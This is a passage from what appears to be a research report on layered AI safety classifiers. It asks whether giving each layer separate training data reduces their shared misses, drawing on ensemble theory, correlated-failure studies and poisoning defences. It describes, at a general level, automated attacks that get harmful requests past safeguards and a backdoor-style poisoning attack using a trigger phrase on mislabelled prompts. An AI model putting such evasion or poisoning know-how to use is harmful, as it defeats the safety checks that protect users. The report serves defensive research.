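When all members have the same expected prediction, as they do when they train in the same way on random halves of a pool, diversity can't exceed the average variance, and combining the members doesn't change the bias. If their expected predictions differ, combining them can also reduce bias. Wood and colleagues discuss this for ensembles that mix different types of model, but the algebra also applies to layers whose predictions differ because their data came from different sources. If one layer's expected score for a harmful prompt is 0.9 and the other's is 0.5, their squared biases average 0.13,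 while the squared bias of the averaged score is 0.09.

Wood and colleagues advise against maximising diversity. Greater diversity reduces the expected loss if bias and variance stay fixed, but in practice they rarely do. In one of their experiments, ensembles of larger networks were less diverse than ensembles of small networks but performed better because their bias and variance were lower.

Diversity also predicted error reduction less reliably when the members themselves changed. Wood and colleagues found an r² above 0.99 between diversity and the reduction in classification errors when they varied only the number of members, but about 0.59 when they kept ten decision trees and varied their depth. Splitting the training data changes the accuracy of every layer, so a rise in disagreement may be weak evidence that the split was worthwhile.

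A safety classifier's decisions to block or allow content are scored with 0/1 loss, which counts a wrong decision as 1 and a right one as 0. The additive formula doesn't hold for this loss, partly because extra variance can make a yes/no decision better or worse. For example, a layer might block prompts that score above 0.50 and have normally distributed scores. If its expected score for a harmful prompt is 0.40, it misses that prompt 84% of the time when the standard deviation is 0.1 and 69% of the time when it is 0.2. If the expected score is 0.60, the same increase in standard deviation raises the miss probability from 16% to 31%.

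Wood and colleagues prove that for 0/1 loss, the difference between the members' average error and the ensemble's error depends on the correct labels, whatever rule combines the members. This includes the OR rule, under which the stack blocks a prompt when two layers disagree about it. Blocking the prompt prevents a miss if it is harmful and causes a false alarm if it isn't.

Krogh and Vedelsby noted that one can estimate ambiguity from unlabelled data, so for squared error a developer could use ordinary traffic to measure how much averaging helps. For a stack, the developer also has to know whether each prompt the classifiers disagreed on was harmful.

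### Good and bad disagreement under the OR rule

Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, dealt with this dependence on labels by counting disagreement separately where the ensemble is right and where it is wrong. For a majority vote on a two-class problem,

ensemble error = average member error − good diversity + bad diversity

Good diversity is disagreement on inputs where the majority is right, so the outvoted errors do no harm. Bad diversity is disagreement on inputs where the majority is wrong, so the outvoted correct votes don't help. Each is measured as the share of members that the majority outvotes on those inputs, averaged over all inputs. Three classifiers that are each right 60% of the time can have a majority-vote error anywhere between 10% and 60%, depending on how their correct votes are spread across inputs.

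The same accounting is simpler under the OR rule. If two layers disagree about a harmful prompt, the stack blocks it and is right, so all disagreement on harmful prompts is good. If they disagree about a harmless prompt, the stack blocks that too and is wrong, so all disagreement there is bad. For two layers,

joint miss rate = average miss rate − ½ × share of harmful inputs on which the layers disagree

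stack false-alarm rate = average false-alarm rate + ½ × share of harmless inputs on which the layers disagree

Suppose again that two full-data layers each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts, 64 of them in common. Each layer catches 36 prompts that the other misses, so they disagree on 72. The number of joint misses is the number of misses per layer minus half the disagreements, or 100 − 36 = 64. If each half-data layer misses 120, the pair has to disagree on more than 112 harmful prompts to have fewer than 64 joint misses. In general, disagreements on harmful prompts have to increase by more than twice the number of extra misses per layer. Any additional disagreement on harmless prompts counts against the split.

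The scores themselves show why the OR rule behaves so differently from averaging. If both layers use the same threshold, the stack blocks whenever the higher of their two scores crosses it. For any two scores,

higher score = average score + √ambiguity

The earlier scores of 0.9 and 0.5 have an average of 0.7 and an ambiguity of 0.04. Adding the square root of the ambiguity, 0.2, to the average gives the higher score, 0.9. Ambiguity reduces squared error in an averaging ensemble whether the prompt is harmful or not, but in a stack it raises the score used to decide whether to block, on harmful and harmless prompts alike. Its net benefit in a stack depends on whether the layers disagree more about harmful prompts than about harmless ones near the threshold, which the decompositions for averages don't measure.

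If both classifiers score the same text at the same time, the developer could average their scores and apply a single threshold. The decompositions would then describe the squared error of the combined score exactly, but still not its misses. Averaging isn't an option when one classifier must rule on the prompt before the main model answers and the other reads the response.

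## How often existing safety classifiers miss the same inputs

The first premise is that shared training data makes layers miss the same inputs. Three studies from 2026 bear on this premise by measuring how often safeguards fail together. Some of the pairs they tested share training data and others clearly don't.

### How difficulty alone makes misses overlap

Differences in difficulty alone make φ positive, so a measured φ has to be compared with the φ that difficulty alone would produce. The table shows two invented pairs of layers, each tested on 1,000 harmful prompts.

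| Prompts | Number | Missed by each layer | Missed by both, first pair | Missed by both, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 40 | 2 | 8 |
| Hard | 200 | 120 | 72 | 96 |
| All | 1,000 | 160 | 74 | 104 |

The first pair's misses are independent among the easy prompts and among the hard ones. Over the whole set, however, both layers miss 74 prompts, compared with about 26 if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.36, all of it due to differences in prompt difficulty. The second pair has a φ of 0.58. Difficulty again accounts for 0.36, so the remaining 0.22 must have another cause, possibly a gap in shared training data.

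Partial φ is the correlation that remains when difficulty is held fixed. If r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between each layer's misses and difficulty,

partial φ = (φ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

Both r₁ and r₂ are 0.60 here, so the partial φ is 0 for the first pair and 0.35 for the second. The second pair's excess of 0.22 and its partial φ of 0.35 measure the same leftover overlap on different scales.

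Wording is one thing that makes harmful requests hard to detect. Karne wrote each of 647 harmful requests in three versions with the same intent, from indirect to blunt. Llama Guard 3 missed 85% of the indirect versions and 6% of the blunt ones, while Qwen3Guard missed 60% and 1%. In a test set with equal numbers of indirect and blunt requests, the two models' misses would have a correlation (φ) of about 0.51 even if they were independent within each wording.

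Both adjustments depend on how well difficulty is measured. A crude measure leaves some of the effect of difficulty in the overlap that remains. A measure based on other classifiers' errors can remove too much. If all the classifiers were trained on the same data, inputs that the data doesn't cover will look hard, and the adjustment will subtract overlap that training on separate data might remove.

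### Two probes with the same training pool

*Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026) offered the strongest apparent support for the first premise. It reported φ between 0.30 and 0.75 for the fifteen measurable pairs in a stack of seven safeguards. Two activation probes that had trained on the same pool of examples and read the same language model at different depths had the highest value. Adjusting for difficulty strengthened their association, as one would expect if they shared a blind spot.

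This result was fragile. When Alotaibi and colleagues graded every outcome five times and took the majority, two other pairs also kept an association. When they recalibrated the thresholds on outside data, the adjusted test for the probes became undefined. They concluded that they could not identify the mechanism behind the overlap from their data.

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment in the later version of the study and added a control. An automated attacker took 100 harmful requests and tried to get past each safeguard separately, in three independent runs. A safeguard failed on a request if the main model, an open model called Vicuna-7B, gave a harmful answer. For the control, they ran the same attack three times with no safeguard. Those runs tended to succeed on the same requests, with a mean φ of 0.620. The φ between two safeguards therefore has to exceed 0.620 to be evidence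 of anything beyond the attack and the choice of requests.

No pair had a φ clearly above the control's. Without the guard model, which failed on only 3% of attempts, the fifteen remaining pairs had φ values from 0.488 to 0.646, with a mean of 0.585. The two probes again had the highest φ, but it was only 0.026 above the control's, and the three estimates for the control differed by up to 0.094.

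Alotaibi and Ahmed also adjusted for difficulty in two ways. First, they fitted a model in which each request has one difficulty for all safeguards. In this model, difficulty alone would produce a mean φ of 0.487, which leaves 0.098 of the observed mean unexplained. Second, they controlled for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, which gave a mean partial φ of 0.171. This measure of difficulty is coarse because it uses only three runs per request, so 0.171 may still include some of the effect of difficulty.

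| Pair | Same training pool | φ | Partial φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer probe and early-layer probe | Yes | 0.646 | 0.268 |
| Early-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | No | 0.631 | 0.261 |
| Likelihood filter and refusal-priming prompt | No | 0.627 | 0.207 |
| Likelihood filter and middle-layer probe | No | 0.584 | 0.069 |
| Middle-layer probe and perturbation aggregator | No | 0.488 | 0.002 |
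| Guard model and likelihood filter | No | 0.110 | 0.089 |

The refusal-priming prompt is a fixed instruction that encourages the main model to refuse, and it has no training data. Even so, its partial φ with the early-layer probe is 0.261, almost the same as the 0.268 between the two probes.

We can't learn much about the effect of training data from the probes' φ, because neither probe blocked any of the prompts the attacker found. The attacks on the two probes were in effect two more attacks on the unprotected model, so φ would have been close to 0.62 whatever the probes had trained on. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 800 of the attacker's prompts to every safeguard, the early-layer probe and the likelihood filter had a φ of 1.000 because neither blocked anything, even though they work in quite different ways. Both probes did block some harmful requests that no attacker had altered (89 and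 21 out of 100), so their misses on such requests would be a better test of the first premise.

The guard model's low φ doesn't show independence either. The guard model failed on 3% of requests and the likelihood filter on 72%, and with those failure rates φ can't exceed about 0.11. Their φ reached that maximum because the filter failed on essentially every request that the guard model failed on.

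The share of the overlap that difficulty explains also depends on the setting. Measured by partial φ, difficulty explained 71% of the overlap with Vicuna, 48% under a second kind of attack and 34% when the main model was Llama-2, which refuses more readily. The Llama-2 figure is the least certain, because so few attacks succeeded that the control φ varied from 0.171 to 0.504 between pairs of runs.

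These correlations compare the results of separate attacks, so they also understate how often an attack would get through the safeguards working together. When the six safeguards other than the guard model were attacked separately, all six failed on the same request 47% of the time, but a direct attack on the six together succeeded 57% of the time.

### Overlap without shared training data

In Karne's test, more pairs share training data. Its two probes and Latent Guard were all trained on prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset from the same project as the guard model WildGuard. These four classifiers form six of the test's 21 pairs, so those six have an evident link through their data. However, 15 of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than independence would predict, so at least nine pairs without an evident link did too. The other guard models' developers may have used some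 of the same data, which would weaken this comparison.

The 344 requests in that test come from the 647, and for 297 of them two automated graders both rated at least one of the main model's answers harmful. When gpt-oss-safeguard and WildGuard each blocked 1% of harmless prompts, 108 requests got past both, compared with about 79 expected if their misses were independent (φ of about 0.34). The excess was smaller at the stricter thresholds that kept the pair's combined false-alarm rate to 1%, with 163 joint misses against 149 expected.

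For some pairs of classifiers, the number of shared misses on these requests couldn't differ much from what independence predicts. Llama Guard 3 missed 321 of the 344 requests and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153, so they had to share at least 130 misses, and independence predicts 143. A count of the pairs that shared more or fewer misses than independence predicts therefore includes some pairs whose result means little.

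Karne attributes much of the overlap to the classifiers all treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. All seven flagged fewer requests as the wording became more indirect. In one experiment, Karne left the text unchanged but shifted Qwen3Guard's activations along the direction that separates indirect from blunt wording. Its detection rate on indirect requests that the main model answered rose from 26% to 100%.

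Different training data can weaken this cue. After fine-tuning on three wordings of each harmful request, Qwen3Guard caught 98% of the requests the main model answered, up from 24%, though it also flagged more harmless text. Fine-tuning on the same data without the multiple wordings raised the rate to only 42%. The content of the data mattered, and splitting a dataset into disjoint parts adds no new content.

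The classifiers in Yang's study of AI agents' actions differ more sharply in training. The rule layer is a set of 174 hand-written text patterns, built without training on labelled examples. The four judges are general chat models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. When an escalation to a human is counted as a miss, the correlation between misses (φ) ranged from −0.025 to 0.051 between the rules and each judge, and from 0.328 to 0.603 between judges.

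Yang also calculates how many independent layers, each with the stack's average miss rate (a geometric mean), would produce each joint miss rate. By this measure, two judges are equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rules with one judge to about 1.9 to 2.1.

Using judges from different companies did little to reduce the overlap. On 431 of the harmful actions, a DeepSeek model had a φ of 0.40 to 0.50 with each of the other four judges and 0.06 with the rules. This is weak evidence against the first premise. Companies make at least some of their own choices about training data, but their models may also have learned from much of the same text.

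Yang did not establish that the rules and judges fail independently. The test required showing that the odds ratio between their misses was between 0.5 and 2, where 1 means independence, and none of the four pairs passed after correction for multiple comparisons. Most pairs had too few joint misses to settle the question.

The rules also had an advantage on this test because their developers had tuned them on 300 of the 1,119 labelled actions and added rules when cases among another 630 exposed gaps. Fixing those gaps removed misses that the judges might have shared, so the rules and judges could look more independent on this test than they would on new actions.

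Results from another team's collection of risky code snippets fit this suspicion. On the 558 snippets that the rules and three judges all assessed, every layer missed more than half. The rules still overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with one another, but they were far from independent. On Yang's scale from complete overlap (0) to independence (1), the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, while pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19.

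Even if the rules and judges clearly missed different actions, that wouldn't show how much of the difference came from training data. The rules match fixed text patterns, while the judges interpret what an action would do, so the two would probably miss different actions even if the judges had learned from the rules' test cases.

### Mislabelled test items

If a test set labels a harmless prompt as harmful, two good classifiers will both let it through, and both will appear to have missed it. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, a report on a classifier for model responses, give a sense of how common such cases are. They reviewed 3,107 errors that an intermediate version of their classifier appeared to make, drawn from their development data and six benchmarks. They judged 66.6% to be genuine errors, 19.4% to be mislabelled test items and 18.1% to be policy disagreements,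 where the benchmark and their own written policy draw the line in different places. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some errors had two causes.)

The reviewers were the classifier's developers, who had an interest in finding fault with the benchmarks, and they applied their own policy. The errors include false alarms as well as misses. Still, if the true share of mislabelled items is anywhere near a fifth, those items could greatly distort measurements of overlap, because they are concentrated among the joint misses.

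Suppose 1,000 prompts are labelled harmful, but 20 of them are harmless and both layers correctly let those through. Each layer also misses 80 of the 980 harmful prompts, independently of the other. Each layer then appears to miss 100 prompts, a fifth of which are labelling mistakes. About 6.5 of the genuine misses coincide by chance, so the layers appear to share about 26.5 misses, three-quarters of which are labelling mistakes. The measured φ is 0.18, although the true value for the harmful prompts is 0.

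Policy disagreements can have the same effect. If both layers' training data was labelled under one policy and the benchmark applies a stricter one, both layers will allow the content on which the two policies differ. Training one layer on data labelled under another policy would lower φ, but whether that makes the stack safer depends on which policy the developer wants to enforce.

Yang limited this problem in one of the three collections of actions by having an independent annotator relabel all 224 original cases and leaving out the 31 on which the labels disagreed. None of the disagreements was between "block" and "allow", and in only five did the annotator choose a warning for a case originally labelled "block". This filtering makes the remaining labels more reliable but favours clear-cut cases. The collection also supplied only 87 of the 560 actions that should have been blocked.

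Errors in grading the outcomes usually lower φ rather than raise it. If a grader makes random mistakes about each layer's result separately, the two results look less alike. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their automated grader changed its verdict on 4.7% of repeated gradings, and they used the majority verdict from five gradings to reduce the effect. When they substituted a human annotator's labels where they had them, the control φ fell from 0.620 to 0.594, and none of the fifteen pairs then exceeded it.

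A developer can check for mislabelled test items with fairly little effort by rereading the joint misses. The two judges discussed earlier, for example, had only 29 joint misses among Yang's 560 actions.

### How much correlation separate data could remove

These studies show that safeguards often fail on the same inputs, but they offer little evidence that shared training data is the reason. Training on separate data could remove, at most, roughly the overlap that input difficulty doesn't explain.

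The pair of judges with 29 joint misses would have had about 6 if their errors had been independent. Across all pairs of judges, with escalations counted as catches, Yang attributes 53.9% of the excess joint misses to input difficulty when difficulty is measured by the other two judges' misses, and 31.8% when the rule layer's misses are also included. If these shares hold for this pair, removing the rest of the excess without losing accuracy would reduce its joint misses from 29 to between 13 and 19.

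That would be a large improvement, but it assumes the whole remainder comes from training data. The judges also received the same instructions and may share other features that separate labelled data wouldn't change. The estimate could also be too low, because measuring difficulty by other judges' misses may count blind spots that all the judges acquired from similar data as difficulty.

The averages from Alotaibi and Ahmed leave less room for each layer to lose accuracy. Suppose two full-data layers each miss 10% of harmful inputs and have a φ of 0.585, the mean in that study. If splitting the data removed all the correlation that difficulty doesn't explain, φ would fall to 0.487. The joint miss rate would then fall only if each layer's own miss rate stayed below about 11.5%. However, most of the safeguards behind these averages barely affected the attacks, so φ could be quite different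 for two effective classifiers.

None of the three studies varied the training data of a pair of layers while keeping everything else the same. The two probes share a main model and a training method as well as a training pool. Karne changed one guard model's training data and measured its accuracy, but that experiment doesn't show how the change affected the model's overlap with another layer.

A direct test would train two layers with the same backbone and training method on 10,000 examples each. In one condition, both layers would train on the same examples with different random seeds, and in the other, each would train on its own set. Each layer gets the same amount of data in both conditions, so any consistent difference in how often both miss the same test prompt would come from sharing examples. Repeating the test with random halves of one pool, and then with datasets from different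 sources, would show whether the origin of the data also matters.

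## Bagging, disjoint splits and full-data ensembles in the machine-learning literature

Since the 1990s, machine-learning researchers have tested ensembles whose members train on different data, mostly using image classifiers. These experiments show how much accuracy classifiers lose when each trains on only part of a dataset, and how independent their errors become. However, the ensembles average or vote instead of following the OR rule, and most of their members train from scratch rather than from a pretrained backbone.

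### How bagging works

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced bagging in 1996. To bag two guard models from a pool of 20,000 labelled prompts, a developer builds each model's training set by drawing 20,000 prompts at random, returning each prompt to the pool before drawing the next. Each model trains on its own set, and the ensemble averages their scores or takes a vote.

Because every prompt goes back into the pool, some enter a set several times and others never do. In a pool of N examples, a given example escapes one draw with probability 1 − 1/N, and escapes all N draws with probability

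(1 − 1/N)^N ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

Each set therefore contains about 63% of the pool's unique examples, or about 12,600 of the 20,000 prompts, and the rest of the set is duplicates. About 8,000 prompts are in both sets, and about 2,700 are in neither.

Dagging is the same procedure with disjoint samples. With two models, each gets 10,000 prompts, not many fewer than the about 12,600 distinct prompts a bagged model gets. With ten models, each gets only 2,000, while the number for bagging stays the same.

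### Why resampling suits decision trees

A decision tree classifies inputs by applying a series of tests. The training procedure picks the test that best separates the examples, divides them by result and repeats this within each group. Changing a few examples can change the first test and all the later ones, so trees trained on slightly different data can disagree a lot. Averaging the predictions of many trees cancels much of this variance.

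The basic procedure for growing a decision tree is deterministic, so two trees grown on the same data are identical and averaging them achieves nothing. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) explain in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that bagging is a good way to create diversity when the learner has no randomness of its own. They add that later researchers could drop bagging for trees once they had put enough randomness into the choice of question at each branch.

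Neural network training already has plenty of randomness, since it starts from random weights, takes the examples in random order and can end in many different solutions. Resampling adds some variety, but each network then trains without 37% of the unique examples.

### Deep networks did better with all the data

*Why M Heads are Better than One* (Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2015) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A single network classified 77.06% of the test images correctly. Averaging four networks trained on the full data from different starting weights raised this to 80.72%. Four bagged networks reached only 78.40%, and individually they did worse than networks trained on the full data.

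To find out whether the accuracy loss came from the missing examples or the duplicates, Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with 31,500 unique images, 63% of the original 50,000. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so they attributed the loss to having fewer unique examples. The bagged networks had another disadvantage, because they all started from the same weights. But when they combined bagging with different starting weights, the ensemble still reached only 78.95%.

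Lee and colleagues also report oracle accuracy, the share of images that at least one member classifies correctly. The remaining images, which every member gets wrong, are the closest equivalent here to joint misses.

| Task and number of networks | One network wrong | All wrong, full data | All wrong, bagged | All wrong, bagged with different starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, four | 22.9% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 10.7% |
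| CIFAR-100, four | 39.8% | 21.4% | 24.5% | 24.8% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet type, five | 43.2% | 29.6% | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet, Network in Network, five | 41.1% | 26.4% | 32.2% | 27.1% |

On CIFAR-10, bagging alone made the errors just different enough to offset the lost accuracy. On the other tasks, it increased the number of images that every network got wrong. The fairest comparison is between the full-data column and the last column, because both use different starting weights. In that comparison, bagging did worse on all four tasks, though the AlexNet difference is not much larger than the variation between trials.

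These figures may even flatter bagging as a model for a stack, because oracle accuracy ignores the false alarms that extra disagreement would cause.

Later work supports the preference for full data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained every network on the entire dataset and found that random starting weights and shuffling produced enough variety, whereas bagging made their results worse. Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, tested film reviews as well as images and also found that bagging reduced accuracy. They attribute this to the limited training data, saying that more randomness makes the members differ more but makes each one worse.

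Bagging has one practical advantage over splitting the data, which is that it leaves some examples in the labelled pool that neither member of a pair trained on, such as the 2,700 prompts in neither set above. A fair estimate of how often both members are wrong needs such examples. Hauptvogel and Igel call this rate the tandem loss and use it to choose each member's weight in the ensemble. Splitting the whole pool between two layers leaves no such examples, so the developer has to set some aside before the split.

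### Seeds change predictions more than resampling does

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, separated the variation caused by the seed from the variation caused by the training data, which bears on why seeds alone work so well. They gave each training example a random weight, trained several networks with different seeds on the weighted data, and repeated this with new weights. Differences between networks with the same example weights come from the seed, and differences between the averages for different example weights come from the data.

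The part due to data was always smaller than the part due to seeds. The average ratio of the first to the second was 0.21 for CIFAR-10, 0.50 for ImageNet and 0.55 for a set of 900 images of skin lesions. The fourth test is the most relevant to guard models, because Jain and Bates fine-tuned a pretrained language model, TinyBERT, to sort 120,000 news articles by topic. The ratio in that test was 0.42.

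If the variance of the scores divides in the same proportion, the choice of data accounts for 0.42/1.42, or about 30%, of the TinyBERT variance. Training two layers on separate samples instead of the same data could remove covariance equal to that share. For an averaged pair, a split would then help only if it raised each layer's variance by less than 30% and left the bias unchanged.

That estimate is rough. Jain and Bates reweighted examples rather than removing them, which may understate the effect of training two models on entirely different samples. They also measured how much predictions vary, not how often two models are both wrong, and TinyBERT is a very small language model (14.5 million parameters). Still, a ratio well below 1 weakens the case for splitting, because a new seed alone produces most of the variety that a new seed and new data would produce together.

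### Disjoint splits for privacy and security

Some developers split their data even though they expect to lose accuracy. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) did so to protect the privacy of people in the training data. Their method, PATE, introduced in *Semi-Supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, trains many "teacher" networks on disjoint parts of the sensitive data. The teachers vote on the labels of non-sensitive examples, with random noise added to the vote counts, and a "student" network learns from those labels. Each record trains only one teacher, so it can change at most one vote, and the noise hides that change.

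Papernot and colleagues used 250 teachers for each of two image collections.

| Image collection | Average teacher | Noisy vote of 250 teachers | One network with all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 83.86% | 93.18% | 99.18% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 83.18% | 87.79% | 92.80% |

The vote was much more accurate than the average teacher, but on MNIST it still made about eight times as many errors as the single network trained on all the data. Some of those errors came from the added noise. The student was more accurate than the vote, at 98.00% on MNIST, because it also learned from thousands of unlabelled images. Papernot and colleagues note that adding teachers eventually stops helping, because each one has too little data to be accurate.

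Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split data to defend against poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training examples to control what a classifier learns. The method assigns each example to one of k parts using a fixed calculation on that example alone, so an attacker can't move other examples by adding new ones. One classifier trains on each part, and the ensemble predicts the class with the most votes.

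The defence comes with a proof. Suppose 35 of 50 classifiers label an image "cat" and 15 label it "dog". Adding or removing one training example changes one part, and so at most one vote. The worst change moves a vote from "cat" to "dog" and shrinks the lead of 20 by 2. After nine such changes "cat" still leads by at least 26 to 24, whatever the attacker wrote in the examples. (Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.)

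Levine and Feizi also tested a variant as a defense against attackers who can change only labels. In this variant, all the classifiers share image features learned from the whole dataset without labels, and only the labels are split. This resembles fine-tuning several guard models from one backbone. The table shows both methods' results on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

| What each part keeps to itself | Parts | Labels per classifier | Average classifier | Vote |
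|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and labels | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% |
| Images and labels | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% |
| Images and labels | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% |
| Labels only | 50 | 1,000 | 89.06% | 90.89% |
| Labels only | 250 | 200 | 86.25% | 90.33% |
| Labels only | 1,000 | 50 | 75.83% | 89.02% |

The two methods use different networks, so shared features alone don't explain the gap between the upper and lower halves of the table. But within the lower half, the average classifier loses less than three points when the labels per classifier drop from 1,000 to 200. That is encouraging for a developer who wants to split the labels for fine-tuning.

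The shared features also seem to reduce the fraction of errors that voting corrects. With 50 parts, voting removes about a third of the average classifier's errors in the first method but only a sixth in the second, even though no two classifiers share a label. The second method's classifiers are more accurate, but a larger fraction of their errors are the same.

### Disjoint data still leaves shared errors

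A vote among many classifiers is a strict test of whether their errors are independent. Levine and Feizi trained 1,200 networks, each on about 50 MNIST images, and the average network was right 77% of the time. Because 77% of 1,200 is far above half, the vote would almost never have been wrong if the errors had been independent, but it was wrong on 4.15% of the test images.

These networks shared no training images, so shared examples can't explain their shared errors. The images behind these errors were hard for any network of this type trained on only 50 examples, which is the effect of difficulty on joint misses described earlier. Many of them would not be hard for a network trained on more data. Papernot and colleagues' full-data network misclassified fewer than 1% of MNIST images, although its architecture was different.

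Splitting the training data can therefore create shared errors as well as remove them. If recognising some kind of harmful prompt takes 15,000 examples, two layers trained on separate sets of 10,000 may both fail to recognise it because neither has enough examples.

Giving each classifier its own random seed can reduce the overlap in their errors, even when they train on disjoint sets of labeled examples. In one MNIST test by Levine and Feizi, with 3,000 parts and shared features, switching from a single seed to separate seeds lowered the average classifier's accuracy from 59.33% to 57.65% but raised the vote's accuracy from 91.60% to 93.90%. In most of their other tests, the seeds made little difference to the vote.

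Majority voting can also reduce false alarms, whereas a stack using the OR rule, which blocks a prompt if any classifier flags it, increases them. Suppose three independent classifiers each miss 10% of harmful prompts and block 1% of harmless ones. A majority vote misses 2.8% of the harmful prompts and blocks 0.03% of the harmless ones. The OR rule misses only 0.1% of the harmful prompts but blocks about 3% of the harmless ones. The accuracy that PATE and Deep Partition Aggregation recover from weak members by voting is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of a stack.

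### How many parts a dataset can support

Two layers need only two parts, far fewer than the ensembles above use. Wang and Feizi (2023) come closer in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, where they test Deep Partition Aggregation with as few as three parts. Their dataset had about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They scored the ensemble on a hard task, naming the right class on the first guess (top-1), and on easier ones, such as including it among 100 guesses (top-100).

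| Parts | Network width | Top-1 accuracy | Top-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (undivided) | 128 | 52.53% | 97.03% |
| 3 | 74 | 35.92% | 92.70% |
| 4 | 64 | 32.06% | 91.95% |
| 7 | 48 | 25.96% | 88.72% |
| 9 | 42 | 23.57% | 86.85% |
| 16 | 32 | 18.29% | 83.17% |

To save computation, Wang and Feizi made the networks narrower as the number of parts grew, so some of the loss comes from the narrower networks rather than from having less data. They report that a network of width 64 trained on all the data reached 50.72%. The networks in the four-part split had the same width, so narrowness alone would explain about 2 of the 20 points lost there. There is no similar comparison for the narrowest networks.

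Wang and Feizi conclude that splitting the data reduces accuracy a little on easy tasks and a lot on hard ones. This is true in percentage points, since splitting into three parts lowered accuracy by 4.3 points at top-100 and 16.6 at top-1. But whether a stack breaks even depends on the factor by which errors grow. Errors grew by a factor of about 2.5 at top-100 (from 2.97% to 7.30%) but only 1.35 at top-1. For a safety classifier that already misses few prompts, a drop of a few points in detection can double or triple its misses.

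To decide how many parts are acceptable, Wang and Feizi propose the data-to-complexity ratio:

maximum number of parts ≈ examples in the dataset / examples one classifier needs to reach the target accuracy

They reason that voting adds little when accuracy is already high, so each member has to be nearly good enough by itself. With the data split into 16 parts, for instance, one member reached 10.93% top-1 accuracy and the vote reached only 18.29%, far below the network trained on the undivided data. Applying the rule takes little compute, because a developer can train one classifier on a small part of the data instead of building the whole ensemble.

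For a stack, the target should be the miss rate that the break-even condition allows, which in the earlier example was 12% if φ fell below about 0.47. Suppose a guard model needs 8,000 examples to reach 12%. A pool of 20,000 then has a ratio of 2.5 and can supply two layers. If the model needs 13,000, the ratio is about 1.5, and halving the pool leaves both layers too weak. Even with a ratio above 2, which shows that the layers would be accurate enough, φ might not fall far enough.

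The two layers' training data can also partly overlap. If each layer trains on 15,000 of the 20,000 prompts and every prompt is used by at least one layer, the layers share 10,000 prompts. Older work on resampling also favoured fairly large samples. Levine and Feizi report a recommendation to draw half the pool independently for each model, so any two models share about a quarter of it. They accept that the small parts they use themselves are not the best choice for accuracy.

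Finite Aggregation, a later defence against poisoning, cuts the data into many small parts and gives each part to several classifiers, so their training sets overlap (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*). With nine parts, for example, nine classifiers could each train on three. The overlap allows nine classifiers instead of three, while each still trains on a third of the data, as in a plain three-way split.

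A planted example is now in the training data of three of the nine classifiers. Some of those three may already vote for the attacker's preferred class, in which case corrupting them gains the attacker less than the worst case for a plain split. Wang and colleagues could therefore prove stronger guarantees than Deep Partition Aggregation offers, with the same accuracy on clean data. Overlap can make each layer more accurate only if each layer gets a larger share of the pool, which doesn't happen in Finite Aggregation.

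### Limiting the reach of corrupted examples

Splitting the training data can keep corrupted examples from reaching every layer, which full-data ensembles can't do, however many seeds they use. Suppose an attacker adds prompts to the pool that ask for harmful things, contain an unusual phrase and are labeled "harmless". A layer that trains on enough of them may learn to pass anything with that phrase. If both layers train on the same pool, both may learn this, and a harmful prompt containing the phrase would then get through the whole stack.

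A modified version of the Deep Partition Aggregation proof applies to the OR rule. If b layers trained on clean data would block a harmful prompt, an attacker has to corrupt all b of them to get it through. When each example trains only one layer, this takes at least b planted examples. With two layers, the guarantee covers only one planted example. Deep Partition Aggregation guaranteed at least half of its CIFAR-10 predictions against nine added or removed examples, but it needed to split the training data into 50 parts, and its vote was right only about 70% of the time.

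The guarantee also covers only misses. An attacker who wants the stack to refuse harmless prompts has to corrupt just one layer, whereas a vote resists both kinds of attack.

A random split gives little protection against larger attacks. If 200 of 20,000 prompts are corrupt, splitting the data at random puts about 100 of them in each half, and both layers still train on data that is 1% corrupt. The split may help against an attack that needs a certain number of examples, but not against one that needs a certain proportion. Even ten planted prompts have only a 0.2% chance of all ending up in the same half.

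Dividing the data by source contains such attacks much better. If the two datasets come from different suppliers and the attacker can reach only one, all 200 corrupt prompts end up in one layer's training data. The same applies to unintentional errors, such as those of a labeller who misunderstood the policy. Wang and Feizi mention Temporal Aggregation, a defence that divides the data by when it was collected, so an attack that starts late or is brief affects only some of the classifiers.

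A developer with a single pool can copy this by keeping all the data from one supplier, labeller or period together when splitting the pool. The same applies to synthetic data, such as the generated examples that Anthropic's pipeline translates and paraphrases. If a prompt is mislabelled and its paraphrases inherit the label, a random split will probably put the error in both halves, so all versions of a prompt should go to the same layer.

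## How much accuracy a safety classifier loses with half the data

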